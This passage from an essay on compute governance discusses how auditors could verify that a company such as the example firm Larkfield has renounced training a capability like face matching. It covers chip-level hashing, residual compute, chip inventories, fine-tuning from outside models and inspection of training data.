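Shavit proposes detecting undeclared training runs with software built into the chips. At random moments, a chip would save a hash of the part of the model in its memory. An inspector would later pick chips at random, read the saved hashes, and ask the company for the training record that matches each one. A hash with no matching record would be evidence of an undeclared run. For an owner of 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that inspecting about 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run that had passed 1.3 × 10^26 operations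 and then continued for as long as it had taken to get there. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 that took about 3 × 10^23 operations, would require about 24,000 inspections a year.

Shavit's scheme needs chips with the right security features, and companies already own hundreds of thousands of chips without them. It also needs a reliable test of the training records, which proof-of-learning did not provide.

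A company could also report one long training run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce. This would prevent the trick but also ordinary fine-tuning, so in practice the verifier would have to trace each model back through all the runs that led to it.

Jobs other than training need records too, because a developer that uses much of its computing to serve customers could describe a hidden training run as customer traffic. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* identifies a property that ordinary use of finished models has and frontier training lacks, and proposes ways to check for it without revealing confidential work. Electricity meters might also help. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026)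 used simulated power data and detected at least 87% of the best-disguised training runs within a day.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that would cover both training and customer traffic with network taps and random re-runs. Zero-knowledge proofs are only a fallback, to be used if they become good enough. That order seems right, since re-runs already take far less computation than the proofs.

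#### Is the residual small enough?

A 2% residual can add up over several quarters, because a company could save a checkpoint at the end of each quarter and continue training from it in the next. The example developer's residuals would total about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in a year, enough for a run above the EU's 10^25 threshold, even though no single quarter's residual would be enough. The verifier should therefore add up the residuals since the date of the promise and compare the total with the compute needed for the run it wants to rule out.

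The amount of computation needed to train a model with the renounced capability can also fall. If better methods cut it to a quarter, an amount of unaccounted-for computation that was safely small two years ago may now be enough.

#### Is the chip inventory complete?

A verifier can't account for what happened in a data centre it doesn't know about. A reader raised this objection to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking AI work between rival states. The author agreed that tracking chips was a very important problem but left it out of scope because the solutions seemed more political than technical.

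Shavit suggests tracking chips from the factory. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so an international body could count the chips leaving each plant and keep a directory of their owners. Nobody has set this up, so a verifier checking one company has to rely on its purchase records, cloud bills and bank payments. These would probably reveal 10,000 hidden chips but not ten.

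The conclusion is less certain than any one of the premises. If a verifier is 90% sure of each of the three premises, and the doubts are independent, the probability that all three hold is only about 73%. The doubts are unlikely to be fully independent, because a company that hides chips would probably also falsify records. Evidence of another kind, such as interviews with the engineers who schedule the computing jobs, would therefore help more at this point than another check of the same records.

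### Applying the argument to Larkfield

The argument works best for very large training runs, but Larkfield could train a face matcher in seven hours on one of the developer's chips. If Larkfield owned eight such chips, it would have 17,280 chip-hours in 90 days. To rule out one new face matcher, it would have to account for all but seven of those chip-hours, and a single unrecorded job that crashed could use more than seven.

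Even perfect accounts would not prove that the company had not trained the model. Shavit's scheme leaves out personal computers, because monitoring them would mean watching what ordinary people do at home. An engineer with a gaming computer a tenth as fast as one of those chips could train the model in about three days. To rule that out, the inventory would need to include every such machine that any employee or contractor could use. An auditor could not compile that list, and a company should not want to.

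Larkfield could still prove something narrower, that its shops' cameras run models it did not train to match faces. It could have an auditor install the new camera software, record the training of every model in that software, and let the auditor check the data for identity labels. A small visitor counter would take little compute to retrain, so the auditor could replay the entire run and avoid the weakness of a 1% sample. Shoppers may care more about what the cameras run than about what is on an engineer's computer, but this proof would not support the claim that Larkfield has stopped developing the technology.

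### Models from outside

A company can also get a new model without training one. It could download a published face matcher, buy one, or take back a copy it once gave a contractor. Copying the weights uses almost no computation, so the residual would not change.

Larkfield could also start a declared run from such a model. It might download a network that already recognises faces, fine-tune it for a few hundred steps to count visitors, and record every step accurately. The data would contain no identity labels and every replay would pass. The visitor counter might still match faces well, because a short fine-tuning run often leaves much of the earlier skill in place. An exclusion query would not reveal this, since it covers only the data in the recorded run.

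The verifier therefore has to ask where the starting weights came from. Akgül and colleagues' system ties the proof to a public starting model, which anyone can download and test for face matching. If the starting model is private, the company should provide the records of the run that produced it and of every earlier run, back to random weights. Where those records don't exist, the verifier can only test the starting model, and a test that finds no face matching doesn't prove the model can't do it.

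### Renamed projects

A face matcher would pass every method described so far if Larkfield lied only about its purpose. The company could list the training run as "visitor analytics", give the correct data and weights, and account for every chip-hour. Cankaya and colleagues distinguish whether a company declared all its work from whether the declared work was allowed, and their network tap can check only the first.

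Scher proposes that inspectors review the code and data of all training on monitored computers, or of all runs above a certain size. The clearest sign that a run trained a face matcher is usually in the labels. Such a network typically trains on many photographs of each person, grouped by identity, and the code rewards it for giving two pictures of the same person similar numbers. A visitor counter needs neither the identity labels nor that reward, so an inspector who knows this could tell the two apart in an afternoon, whatever the project was called.

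A company that won't show its data to inspectors might one day be able to prove facts about the data without revealing it. In the design by Peigné and colleagues, a company could commit in advance to keeping a certain kind of material below a set share of its data. A public program would examine random samples, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm its results. If 1% of Larkfield's images were labelled faces and the program recognised every one in the sample, checking 4,605 random images would be practically certain to find some. If they made up 0.01%, the same check would miss them all about 63% of the time. In a collection of 100 million images, 0.01% is 10,000 photographs, which may be enough to fine-tune a model that has already learned some features of faces.

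Inspectors would have more trouble with a general-purpose model. A large model trained on ordinary pictures and captions may learn to compare faces without any identity labels, because captions often name the people in the picture. Its developer could truthfully say it never set out to build facial recognition, and the training records would support this. Whether training such a model breaks a renunciation depends on whether the company promised to stop pursuing the capability or not to have it.
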